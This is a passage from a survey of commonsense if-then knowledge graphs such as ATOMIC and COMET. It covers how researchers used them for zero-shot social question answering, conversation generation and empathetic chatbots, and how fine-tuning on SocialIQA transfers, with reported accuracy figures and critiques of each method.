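There is some evidence that language models make systematic errors about causes. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT models tend to infer causes where there are none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely mention that two events are unconnected. This is another case of reporting bias, and it would be especially harmful in a graph of causes and effects. Alibaba's Qwen models often make the opposite error, failing to infer a cause even when the text supports one, so a graph's mistakes depend partly on which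 model wrote it.

PCoKG shows how a stereotype can enter a graph. In one entry, a person of the analytical type INTP makes some money and then wants to "dive deeper into the theoretical aspects" of it. Few people of any personality type would want that. The student raters may not catch such errors, because they judged whether an answer fits the type as psychologists describe it, and no one asked real people of each type what they would want. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Myers-Briggs scheme has critics.

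Gaps in a generated knowledge base are harder to find than errors because raters see only the triples the model wrote. An example outside commonsense reasoning suggests how a gap could carry over to a student model trained on another model's text. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on writing logical formulas. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.8%, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 69.9%. The paper's explanation is that DeepSeek-R1's text contained little of this kind of work.

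A teacher model encodes much more than its training text states outright, though the objection is right that distillation adds nothing the teacher lacks. Few people write that a jogger needed running shoes, but raters accepted 78.5% of Curie's unfiltered inferences. Models still had trouble with harder situations in *SocialNLI* (2025), where people checked explanations that models wrote for inferences about sarcastic or ironic conversations. They rated 85.2% of the explanations from OpenAI's o1 as accurate and 80.4% of GPT-4o's, compared with 92.6% of those written by people. The test covered only 27 inferences, and stronger models have appeared since.

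Defenders of distillation also reply that knowledge written as text can be inspected. Anyone can search NovATOMIC for leaked test questions, count its stereotypes and delete entries before a model trains on it. The critic's results show that deletion works. But West and colleagues warn that biased inferences may get past their critic, and that training on them could amplify the bias.

Inspection also has to cover enough examples to find rare problems. The ATOMIC10x paper reports a check of 100 examples for harmful content, which found one with adult content and nothing worse. A sample that small could miss a problem affecting 2% of the graph, or about 130,000 triples.

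### What people still have to supply

All of these projects start from something people wrote. ATOMIC10x needed 100 events and a set of examples for each relation, I2D2 took 8,500 goals from ATOMIC, and PCoKG drew all its events from ATOMIC 2020. The critics needed between 10,000 and 20,000 human judgments each. This is far less work than writing a graph, but the human writing and judgments determine what counts as common sense. Bhagavatula and colleagues note that their raters came from North America, so their collection mostly records what North Americans believe.

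Human-written triples also provide test material that no model wrote. Li and colleagues scored models by how closely their wording matched PCoKG's own entries. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on PCoKG, scored 14.5 on BLEU, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.7. As with COMET and GPT-3, much of that gap probably comes from differences in phrasing. The student model trained on ATOMIC10x was tested more fairly, because its questions came from a graph that GPT-3 had not written and people judged its answers.

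Some applications still rely on the human-written graph. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) describes a system for replying to people who are upset or excited. The system gets its inferences from the BART version of COMET, trained on ATOMIC 2020. ATOMIC10x could not replace ATOMIC 2020 for inferences about other people's feelings and wants, because it leaves those relations out.

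## How is if-then knowledge used to answer questions and hold conversations?

Researchers have added if-then knowledge to larger systems in three ways. COMET can generate inferences about a situation when a question arrives. A program can turn ATOMIC's triples into practice questions to train a model before it is tested. In conversation, inferences about what a speaker feels and wants can guide the reply.

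Most of the question-answering experiments are zero-shot, meaning the system never trains on questions from the benchmark used to test it. It therefore can't learn SocialIQA's annotation artifacts, so a rise in its score is better evidence that the added knowledge helped.

### Building a graph for each question

In one SocialIQA question, Kai sees that things are getting out of control and keeps his temper. That event is too specific for any knowledge graph, but COMET can still write inferences about it. Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi (2019), in *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering*, used this ability to build a small graph for each question:

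1. COMET reads the situation and writes one inference for each relation, such as that Kai stays calm or wants to avoid trouble. Simple rules discard useless output, such as "none".
2. The program links each answer option ("relieved", "scared" and "anxious") to the situation and to every inference.
3. COMET scores how well each answer follows from the situation and from each inference.
4. The program adds up the support for each answer and picks the one with the most.

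The average graph has 10.6 nodes, which are the situation, the three answers and about seven inferences.

Some answers are probable whatever happened. "Happy", for instance, is a common answer to any question about feelings. The score therefore measures how much an inference raises an answer's probability:

$$\phi_{ga} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{s=1}^{|a|}\Big[\log P(y_s \mid y_{<s}, g, q) - \log P(y_s \mid y_{<s}, q)\Big]$$

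Here $g$ is the inference, $q$ is the question, and $y_1$ to $y_{|a|}$ are the tokens of the answer $a$. If COMET gives "happy" a probability of 0.2 with or without the inference, "happy" scores 0. If the inference raises the probability of "drained" from 0.001 to 0.01, "drained" scores 2.3 and is chosen, although "happy" is still more probable.

The program then combines the scores:

$$\phi_a = \phi_{ca} + \log\sum_{g} \exp(\phi_g + \phi_{ga})$$

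The term $\phi_{ca}$ is the answer's score given the situation alone, and $\phi_g$ is the average log-probability that COMET assigned to the inference's tokens when generating them. An inference with a low probability under COMET therefore counts for less.

In one question, Jesse drives Ash to the airport, and the task is to say how Jesse feels afterwards. The inference that Jesse wants to go home favours "drained", the right answer. The inference that Jesse wanted to be helpful favours "went to the ticket counter", which isn't a feeling. "Drained" gets the higher combined score. A reader can follow the path from each inference to an answer and see which inference decided the result. Sometimes a path leads to the right answer for a bad reason. When Taylor runs for home plate in a baseball game, the path to the right answer, "wanted to score", goes through the inference that Taylor wants to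 be home. The system answered wrongly because another path, through the inference that Taylor wanted to celebrate, outweighed it.

On SocialIQA's test questions, the largest GPT-2 model that Bosselut and colleagues tried scored 42.4%. COMET scored 49.0% when it evaluated the answers directly from the situation, and 52.6% when it used a graph of inferences. Most of the gain came from COMET's training on ATOMIC. The graph added 3.6 points, and only 1.4 on the development questions. With ten candidate inferences for each relation, the average graph grew to 83 nodes, but accuracy on the development questions stayed at 50%. Bosselut and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates noisy inferences, but concede that it has trouble using a richer graph.

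SocialIQA was derived from ATOMIC, so its answers might have appeared in COMET's training data. But COMET was trained only on ATOMIC's training events, and a search for overlapping wording found matches for only 34 of the 1,954 development questions.

The graph gave a similar small gain on a set of short stories where the system must name the characters' emotions. COMET with the graph had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms, of 39.1, compared with 37.2 for COMET alone and 36.4 for GPT-2. Models trained on the task reached 65.9.

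### Letting a model question itself

COMET needed hundreds of thousands of human-written triples. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, tested whether an ordinary language model could supply the missing knowledge instead. The model completes standard openings, such as "What is the purpose of", to make questions about the situation, then answers them. A language model rescores the options with each answer added to the text, and the system keeps the one added sentence that makes each option most probable.

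One test question asks which of two graduates, Brett or Ian, took longer to find a job, when one of them had an internship. The model generates a question about the purpose of the internship and answers that it is to help people find jobs, which connects having an internship to finding work quickly. SocialIQA's questions can also serve as prompts. When asked why Austin fought for Quinn's life on the operating table, the model answers that Austin wanted to keep Quinn alive, which is close to the gold answer.

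Self-talk raised accuracy on SocialIQA's test questions from 41.1% to 43.9%. When COMET generated the added sentences, accuracy reached 45.3%. The method helped on four of the six tests but clearly lowered accuracy on one, CommonsenseQA, from 37.2% to 32.4% on the development questions.

When Shwartz and colleagues then asked crowdworkers about the sentences that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the workers found only about 40% of them helpful. For SocialIQA, they judged 76% of COMET's sentences correct and no more than 50% of any general model's, though question-answering accuracy differed by only 1.4 points. A sentence can apparently help just by containing words that make the right option more probable, even if the sentence is false. Correct sentences also sometimes did harm. Among the sentences that turned a right answer into a wrong one, 12.4% pointed to an alternative that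 was also correct.

### Turning triples into practice questions

A model can learn from if-then knowledge beforehand instead of consulting it at question time. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, turned ATOMIC into 535,000 multiple-choice training questions. A template joins a triple's event and relation into a question, a random name replaces PersonX, and the triple's inference becomes the right answer. The two wrong answers come from other triples with the same relation whose events share no keywords with the question's event.

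In one example, Robin "takes the fifth", meaning that Robin refuses to answer questions in court. The question asked is what Robin wanted, and the right answer is to withhold information. The wrong options, to go to the cinema and to hear what they think, come from unrelated events.

The model doesn't learn to output a letter. It scores each option by how probable it finds the words of the whole sentence, and training widens the gap between the right option and the others:

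$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \neq y}\max(0,\ \eta - S_y + S_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of options, $S_y$ is the average log-probability of the words with the right option, $S_i$ is the same average for a distractor, and $\eta$ is the target gap between the two scores. With $\eta = 1$, a right answer at −2.0 and a distractor at −2.5 add 0.5 to the sum. Once the gap reaches 1, that distractor adds nothing and no longer affects training.

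This raised RoBERTa-large from 47.3% to 63.1% on SocialIQA's development questions, a much larger gain than COMET had got from using a graph at question time. Ma and colleagues also ran two comparisons that help explain the gain.

The same model reached only 53.9% when it was trained on the same ATOMIC material as plain statements, with each question joined to its right answer and no distractors. Training it to tell good answers from bad ones therefore helped more than training it on the facts alone.

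They also built questions from ConceptNet and two other general resources. Training on these raised SocialIQA accuracy to 54.8%, a gain nearly half as large as the one from ATOMIC's questions. ATOMIC's questions also raised RoBERTa's score on CommonsenseQA, a test about everyday concepts, from 45.0% to 64.2%. ATOMIC holds very little about everyday objects, so much of that improvement must come from learning how to compare options. On SocialIQA, ATOMIC's questions gave about eight points more than the general resources did, and this difference is the best estimate of what ATOMIC's social content added.

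### When a distractor is also right

The weakness of this method is that some distractors are correct answers, because ATOMIC is incomplete. Researchers call these false negatives. For example, if the question is what someone wants after playing football, a program may pick "have a drink" as a wrong answer. Training then teaches the model that people don't want a drink after playing football.

Attempts to make the questions harder lowered accuracy on SocialIQA. It dropped to 51.6% when Ma and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the question, and to 51.8% when they kept only questions that were difficult for a simple model. They found that many of the remaining questions had more than one right answer, a risk that SocialIQA's own filter also carried. Even the ordinary questions were imperfect, and people chose the intended answer only 78% of the time in a sample of 50 ATOMIC questions.

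*CAR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) compares events by the broader concepts they fall under. In one triple, PersonX arrives at a bar and wants to relax. In another, PersonX is at a casino and wants to have a drink. "Bar" and "casino" are different keywords, so the older method could use "to have a drink" as a wrong answer to a question about the bar. CAR rejects it because bars and casinos are both places of entertainment. CAR also uses these concepts to create new triples, since what holds for a football game may hold for tiring events in general.

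Raters, who were among the paper's authors, found false negatives in 45.7% of the questions made by the older method and 22.7% of CAR's. Halving the errors raised accuracy on SocialIQA only modestly, from 62.1% to 64.0% for the language model DeBERTa-v3-large and from 63.1% to 64.0% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large did slightly better (64.8%) with the stricter choice of distractors and none of the new triples. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of questions can probably tolerate many mislabelled ones, as long as the answer marked correct is usually better than the distractors.

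Questions made from ATOMIC10x, the much larger graph that GPT-3 generated, worked less well than those made from ATOMIC. DeBERTa reached 59.7% with them and RoBERTa 58.5%. Wang and colleagues blame false negatives, since GPT-3's inferences are often vague enough to fit many events. Their own count gives this little support, because raters found false negatives 42.7% of the time in questions from a sample of ATOMIC10x, slightly less often than for ATOMIC. ATOMIC10x also lacks relations about other people, which may matter more, since over a quarter of SocialIQA's development questions need them.

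The table sets these systems beside general models, using SocialIQA's development questions. None of the models trained on SocialIQA.

| System | Added knowledge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (762 million parameters) | none | 42.5% |
| GPT-2 with self-talk | sentences from GPT-2 | 46.2% |
| COMET, judging answers directly | ATOMIC triples | 48.7% |
| COMET with a graph for each question | ATOMIC triples | 50.1% |
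| RoBERTa-large | none | 47.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | questions from ConceptNet and others | 54.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | questions from ATOMIC | 63.1% |
| RoBERTa-large with CAR's distractors | questions from ATOMIC | 64.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 68.0% |
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | none | 69.5% |
| People | | 86.9% |

By 2023, ChatGPT, a general chatbot with no added knowledge, had beaten every system trained on ATOMIC at SocialIQA, the test built from ATOMIC. It was given only the question, with no worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. CAR's paper emphasizes that its best model beat ChatGPT on average over five tests, by 73.9% to 70.2%. That lead depends heavily on WinoGrande, where CAR was ahead by 15 points. ChatGPT was ahead by about five points on both SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA.

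### Scoring statements

A model can also use knowledge graphs to learn whether a single statement is plausible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built such a model, *Vera*, from the part of T5 that reads text, with about five billion parameters. Vera takes one sentence and returns a score between 0 (certainly wrong) and 1 (certainly right). According to a February 2023 report, ChatGPT wrote that a marble would sink in mercury because the marble is much less dense than mercury. Vera scored that statement 0.04 and a corrected version, in which the marble floats, 0.96.

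Vera's training had two stages. The first used about six million statements from ATOMIC 2020 and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements. To make false statements, a program swapped the subject of each entry for a random one, so here too some statements labeled false are actually true. The second stage used about 400,000 statements from 19 question sets, with each option rewritten as a sentence. Liu and colleagues put the cleaner data last, which worked better than mixing the two sources or using either alone. Accuracy fell on every group of tests when they left out the first stage, but this removed both ATOMIC 2020 and GenericsKB, so ATOMIC's contribution is unknown.

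On five tests that were new to Vera but similar to the ones it was trained on, Vera averaged 81.7% and GPT-4 77.4%. On seven that differed more, Vera averaged 83.4%, GPT-3.5 78.9% and GPT-4 70.3%. Liu and colleagues warn that these figures may understate GPT-4's ability because OpenAI didn't let them see the probabilities behind its answers.

Vera can also filter knowledge that other models write. A question-answering model scored 60.5% on its own, 67.4% when GPT-3 added relevant statements, and 70.7% when Vera removed the statements it scored at 0.5 or below. True statements helped more than false ones here, which the self-talk results had left in doubt.

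Vera is less useful in social situations, where the right inference often depends on details. It judges standalone statements, and Liu and colleagues note that rewording a statement or adding a negation can mislead it.

### Writing conversations from triples

Researchers who want to train a chatbot for everyday talk have few real conversations to use, because people seldom record them and privacy rules protect the ones they do. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, had GPT-3.5 write them from ATOMIC10x. One begins with the triple "PersonX moves a step closer to the goal, xNeed, to take the first step":

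1. A template and a random name turn the triple into sentences. Madeleine took the first step, and she moves a step closer to the goal.
2. GPT-3.5 expands these into a short story, in which her coach's encouragement helps her.
3. GPT-3.5 names the other speaker if the triple mentions only one person. In this case it is the coach.
4. GPT-3.5 writes the conversation. Madeleine worries that she isn't progressing fast enough, and the coach reassures her.

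The team generated 2.2 million conversations at about two cents each. They removed those that were malformed, unsafe, or no longer about the event in the triple, which left 1,486,896. In a check of 100 conversations, most raters agreed that 88 still contained the knowledge in the original triple.

To find out what the triples contributed, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 100 conversations without them, instructing it only to write a long, in-depth conversation between two people. Judges preferred SODA's conversations on every measure except natural flow, where the difference could be chance. The conversations written without triples were duller, less specific and less varied in vocabulary.

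This shows that GPT-3.5 needs to be given a subject, but not that the subject must come from ATOMIC10x. The team didn't try random topics or story openings, which might have worked as well. Models of the GPT-3 family had written the triples, so GPT-3.5 gained little new knowledge from them. The triples probably helped mainly by spreading the conversations over a wide range of situations.

The team trained a chatbot called COSMO on SODA. On conversations from DailyDialog, an older collection not used in its training, judges preferred the replies of the 3-billion-parameter version to the original human ones 55% of the time. On SODA conversations, a test that should favour COSMO, a larger version performed about as well overall as GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. Judges found its replies more natural than ChatGPT's (61% to 39%) but much less specific (30% to 70%).

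### Replying to feelings

SODA uses if-then knowledge once, to produce training data, whereas empathetic chatbots use it during the conversation. Sabour, Zheng and Huang built one of the first chatbots to do this with COMET, described in *CEM* (2021). They trained it on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 conversations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions.

COMET reads the speaker's last message and generates five inferences for each of five relations. xReact covers the speaker's feelings, while xIntent, xNeed, xWant and xEffect cover the situation. The team left out xAttr because they didn't think an empathetic listener should judge the speaker's character. Separate parts of the network process the feelings and the situation, and another layer learns how much weight to give each before the system writes its reply.

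In one conversation, the speaker felt ready for a puppy and told people so. COMET inferred that the speaker was happy, excited and hopeful, and wanted a dog and a companion. CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" Two older systems without COMET apparently misread "ready" and congratulated the speaker on being proud.

CEM identified the speaker's emotion 39.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 33.8% without the inferences about feelings, and to 36.4% without those about the situation. A simpler system with no COMET inferences scored 33.6%, so the knowledge seems to raise accuracy by about five percentage points on this task.

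COMET's effect on the replies is less clear. In 100 comparisons with each of three older systems, judges more often found CEM's replies more empathetic (for example, 52% to 38% against one, with the rest ties). But CEM was also trained to avoid stock phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that", and this alone made its replies more varied. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask judges to compare CEM with a version that lacked only COMET.

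*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, which extends CEM, shows how unreliable COMET's inferences can be. In one conversation, a speaker complains that friends never pay and always look over when the bill comes. COMET inferred that the speaker felt annoyed, angry, happy, sad and satisfied, and had first needed to go to the store. The system learns a filter that gives each relation more or less weight, and it consults the weighted inferences for every word of the reply. It raised emotion accuracy from CEM's 39.1% to 46.1%, but not all of that gain comes from better use of COMET, because the new system also reads a short description of the speaker's situation, which CEM never saw. Removing the filter left emotion accuracy slightly higher, at 46.9%, but made the replies more repetitive.

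### Adding the knowledge to stronger models

All the empathetic systems in that paper's main comparison are small specialized networks, so its scores don't show whether COMET would improve a large general model. *Reasoning before Responding* (2023) combines COMET with ChatGPT. COMET infers what the speaker wants and feels, and these inferences go into ChatGPT's prompt, together with example conversations that COMET has annotated in the same way. ChatGPT first writes the intention and feeling its reply should express, and then the reply.

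Other researchers use ATOMIC's relations without its contents. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, for example, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a reply for each relation. The new replies were 35% longer than the originals. The researchers think the added commonsense probably explains some of the extra length, but that language models also tend to be wordy even when told to be brief.

An explicit graph is easier to justify when a model has to connect words with pictures. *MMCOMET* (2026) adds images to ATOMIC 2020, giving nearly a million entries that a model can look up when it reasons or writes about a picture. Entries with images helped more than text entries or knowledge written by a language model, especially on tasks that need more reasoning. But the system also has a component that decides which kind of knowledge to fetch for each task, and it can decide to fetch none.

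## What does a model learn by training on SocialIQA's questions?

In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested whether training on SocialIQA's questions helps a model on other tests. They fine-tuned BERT-large on SocialIQA and then on a much smaller commonsense test, a method called sequential fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained BERT-large on the smaller test alone.

The SocialIQA team used three small tests. COPA, on causes and effects, has 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. The Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 sentences in which a program must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence. The third test, DPR, is a larger and somewhat easier set of the same kind. The Winograd set is too small to train on, so the team trained on DPR instead.

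| Test | Training | Best run | Average run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | COPA only | 80.8% | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| COPA | SocialIQA first | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0 |
| Winograd | DPR only | 67.0% | 65.5% | 1.0 |
| Winograd | SocialIQA first | 72.5% | 69.6% | 1.7 |
| DPR | DPR only | 79.4% | 71.2% | 3.8 |
| DPR | SocialIQA first | 84.0% | 81.7% | 1.2 |

The averages are a better guide than the best scores, because the best run is the one that happened to score highest on the test questions. On COPA and DPR, the average rose about twice as much as the best score, and the runs varied less. So part of the benefit was that fewer runs went badly. The paper describes this as a general gain in stability, but the runs varied more on the Winograd sentences.

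### Was it the social content?

To test whether any large set of multiple-choice questions would work as well as SocialIQA, the team repeated the COPA experiment with SWAG, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short description. SWAG is about as large as SocialIQA, but BERT-large reached only 76.2% on COPA after training on it. The paper does not specify whether this is a best or an average score. If it is the best, training on SWAG lowered the COPA score, and if it is the average, training on SWAG raised it by about one point. Either way, BERT-large scored higher after training on SocialIQA.

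Size and a multiple-choice format are therefore not enough to explain the gain. Sap and colleagues conclude that the social and emotional content helped, but the datasets also differ in that people wrote SocialIQA's wrong answers while programs generated SWAG's, and SWAG has no separate question. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the social content from the effects of these other differences.

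Later experiments with RoBERTa make the social explanation less certain. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) tested SocialIQA among many datasets for the first stage of training. It concluded that datasets requiring complex reasoning help most, such as HellaSwag, SWAG's harder successor. In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, Chang and Lu (2021) tried two first stages that require almost no reasoning. In one, they deleted the opening of every HellaSwag item, so the model could learn only to spot the ending that wasn't machine-written. In the other, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half and had GPT-2 write three false second halves for each.

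Both worked about as well as the full HellaSwag on a range of target tests, including SocialIQA itself. Training on as few as 2,000 of the items without openings noticeably improved scores. Other simple tasks, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical or spotting endings with scrambled words, often lowered them. Chang and Lu suggest that a good first stage teaches the model to sum up a text's meaning in a form that suits a classifier, which RoBERTa's pretraining does not do. They also found that the best score improves less when the target test has a larger training set, so COPA, with 500 training questions, was a favourable case.

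Other datasets also help with COPA. In *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021), RoBERTa scored 56.7% on COPA without first training on another dataset, 78.5% after training on Cosmos QA and 79.0% after training on ART. Cosmos QA has questions about everyday narratives, and ART has the model explain how a story got from its beginning to its end. Training on a grammar test raised the score only to 63.6%. The larger gains may come from stories about ordinary life, and SocialIQA is one of several sources of them.

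### More questions or a better starting model

Sap and colleagues also measured how BERT-large's accuracy changed with the number of SocialIQA questions it was trained on. A few hundred were enough for it to clearly beat chance, and the gains began to level off at about 20,000. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that it would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80%, about 30 times as many as SocialIQA has.

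Better pretraining raised scores on SocialIQA without anyone having to write more training questions. In *Go Beyond Plain Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same 33,410 questions. RoBERTa-large, which is barely bigger than BERT-large but was pretrained on much more text, scored 78.0%. When fine-tuned on a random tenth of the questions, it still scored 72.3%, six points more than BERT-large fine-tuned on all of them. A small recurrent network with no pretraining scored about 52%. By 2026, general models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored above 80% without their testers fine-tuning them on SocialIQA.

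The estimate of a million training questions was reasonable for BERT-large, but it is a poor guide to how hard the questions are for other models. Since RoBERTa could not have learned much about people from 3,341 questions, SocialIQA's training questions seem mostly to help a model apply what it already knows.

Fine-tuning is also unreliable. Over 36 runs with different settings, Chang and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored from 32.9%, about chance, to 78.0%, with an average of 63.8%. When they also trained the model to fill in hidden words during fine-tuning, as it had in pretraining, the average rose to 69.4%, but the best score hardly changed.

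They tried four other changes:

- letting the model see all three options while it scores one of them (78.9%)
- adding a layer that compares the context, question and answer with one another (79.2%)
- adding GPT-2's summary of the text to RoBERTa's (up to 79.7%)
- training first on HellaSwag, Cosmos QA and WinoGrande (79.3%)

These gains are at most 1.7 points on 1,954 development questions, so some of them could be due to chance. A majority vote of five systems scored 81.1% on the development questions but 78.3% on the hidden test questions. Part of this drop is to be expected, because the team had picked the version of each system that scored best on the development questions.

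Chang and colleagues deleted parts of the input at test time to see what the fine-tuned RoBERTa model relied on. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 52.2% without the context, 57.8% without the question and 40.0% with only the answers. The last figure is above chance, so the model had learned some of SocialIQA's annotation artifacts, but most of its accuracy above chance depended on the context and the question.

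### Training on several tests together

In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) combined SocialIQA with five other multiple-choice commonsense tests and compared three ways of using any five of the tests to improve a model on the sixth, the target. In multitask training, the model trains on all six at once. In sequential training, it trains on the other five together and then on the target alone. In the third method, it trains on all six together and then on the target alone.

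T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, scored 73.8% on SocialIQA without training on other tests, 74.8% with multitask training, 75.2% with the third method and 75.5% with sequential training. On WinoGrande, multitask training lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 72.1%, while sequential training raised it to 78.7%.

Lourie and colleagues argue that the final score misses much of the benefit, so they also measured how many training questions each method saves. On CommonsenseQA, a model already trained on the six tests needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA questions to match a model trained only on 10,000 of them. On SocialIQA, the three methods differed little by this measure.

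Adding ATOMIC's triples to the training data raised SocialIQA accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%. The scores with full training data also show a gain of 1.2 points on WinoGrande, although Lourie and colleagues report that only SocialIQA benefited and suggest that this is because its questions came from ATOMIC. The gain on SocialIQA was much smaller than the 16 points that Ma and colleagues got by turning ATOMIC into practice questions for a model that had never trained on SocialIQA. A model that already has 33,000 SocialIQA questions probably has less to gain from the triples, and Lourie and colleagues also did not turn the triples into questions.

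The largest version, UNICORN, started from T5-11B and scored 83.2% on SocialIQA, close to the 84.4% that people scored on the test questions. T5-11B is 14 times as large as T5-large, so the size of the starting model probably contributed more than the extra tests.

SocialIQA has also been combined with other datasets for training. *Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the training sets of UnifiedQA-v2, a general question-answering model. Instruction tuning extends this approach by training a chatbot on many kinds of task written as requests. If those tasks include SocialIQA, the chatbot's score on the development questions is not zero-shot, even if it never saw those particular questions.

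### Does practice on one test help with another?

If a model learns common sense from SocialIQA, it should do fairly well on other commonsense tests without training on them. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, trained a RoBERTa system on each of five tests and measured its accuracy on all five. The tests include αNLI, which is built on ART, PIQA, which covers physical tasks, and CycIC, which covers general knowledge such as times and sizes.

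| Trained on | αNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| SocialIQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

The system always did worse on a test it had not trained on. Kejriwal and Shen conclude that such models do not generalize well and have probably learned the biases of particular datasets. Still, the system trained on SocialIQA beat chance by 19 to 35 points on the other four tests. On CycIC, it beat the other three systems that had not trained on that test by more than six points. The experiment has no scores for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of this performance came from SocialIQA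 rather than pretraining.

Transfer from other tests to SocialIQA was weak, with the system scoring between 49.3% and 53.1% after training on another test. Ma and colleagues' RoBERTa-large had scored 47.3% without fine-tuning, though they used a different method to score the answers. Chang and colleagues got 63.7% by training on Cosmos QA, which has the same layout of context, question and answers, so some of what transfers is probably familiarity with the layout.

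Training on SocialIQA also seems to teach a model about the dataset's distractors. In Kejriwal and Shen's experiment, the system trained on SocialIQA correctly answered 66 development questions on which the other four systems all chose the same wrong answer. In one, Aubrey gets gas and some snacks for a drive, and the question is why. The options are to find a gas station to stop at, to make a snack and to have fuel. Finding a gas station comes before the event, which is the kind of wrong answer that question switching produces. A system that has seen thousands of these may learn to check the order of events, which is useful in general, or only to distrust a certain kind of phrase.

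### Rewarding the gold answer

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the gold answer. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own text and becomes more likely to produce text that earned a high numerical reward. The reward can be computed from SocialIQA's gold answers even when the text is not itself an answer.

Liu and colleagues used this to train Rainier, a model that writes a helpful fact about a question for a second model to read. Rainier started as T5-large and first learned to imitate facts that GPT-3 had written. Then it wrote its own, and a fixed question-answering model answered each question with and without the new fact. The reward was

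$$r = \frac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(m_k) - \tanh(m_0)\big]$$

Here $m_0$ is the gold answer's score minus the best distractor's score without the fact, and $m_k$ is the same gap with the fact. A negative gap means the model would choose wrongly. If a fact moves the gap from −1 to 1, the answer changes from wrong to right and the reward is 0.76. Moving it from 1 to 2 gives a reward of only 0.10, because the answer was already right. A penalty for drifting too far from the model from the imitation stage keeps the facts readable.

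In one SocialIQA question, Sydney rubs Addison's head because Addison has a headache, and the model has to predict what will happen to Sydney. After Rainier generated the statement that a good deed will be rewarded, the second model switched to the correct answer, that Sydney will receive thanks.

Rainier raised accuracy on SocialIQA's test questions from 57.2% to 59.0%. On the development questions, accuracy was slightly higher with facts from the GPT-3 model that Rainier had imitated, which is 16 times its size, than with Rainier's own (58.3% to 57.0%). Rainier was slightly ahead of GPT-3 on average across five tests from its training, but GPT-3 was ahead by 3.5 points on four new tests. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points on the familiar tests and 0.8 on the new ones, so much of the gain from it was specific to the training datasets.

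Rainier's reward depends only on whether a fact helps, not on whether it is true. Expert annotators judged 64% of the facts correct and 25% false. People judged 84% of the facts that corrected an answer to be helpful. Those facts also helped question-answering models that were not used in training, so Rainier is unlikely to have merely found quirks in one model.

### Social-R1

By 2026, models were writing out their reasoning before they answered, and researchers began to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, argue that rewarding only the gold answer encourages a model to pick an option and invent reasons afterwards. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 700 theory-of-mind questions from a set called ToMBench-Hard and kept another 100 for testing. The questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge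 and indirect speech. In one, Mike sees a hammer on top of a transparent box and leaves, and Mary moves it inside. When Mike comes back, Mary should expect him to know that the hammer is in the box, because he can see through the sides. A model that has only memorized the usual story, where the box is opaque, gets this wrong.

The reward for each response combines five terms:

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}}\,\big(w_o R_{\text{out}} + \tau\,(w_s R_{\text{struct}} + w_c R_{\text{content}})\big)\,R_{\text{len}}$$

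- $R_{\text{out}}$ rewards the gold answer.
- $R_{\text{struct}}$ rewards reasoning in four steps: noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and choosing a response. GPT-4o judges this.
- $R_{\text{content}}$ rewards steps that rest on the story. A small model scores them after learning from 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning.
- $R_{\text{len}}$ penalizes repetition and reasoning that is too short or too long.
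- $R_{\text{fmt}}$ checks that the reasoning and answer are in the required format.

The $w$ terms and $\tau$ are weights. Because the length and format terms multiply everything else, a correct answer in the wrong format can score zero. The weights on structure and content rise during training, so the model first learns to answer correctly and then to reason well.

The table shows accuracy before and after training. Only ToMBench-Hard and ToMBench, an older test, resemble the training questions.

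| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench-Hard | 39.8% | 62.8% | 34.0% | 48.5% |
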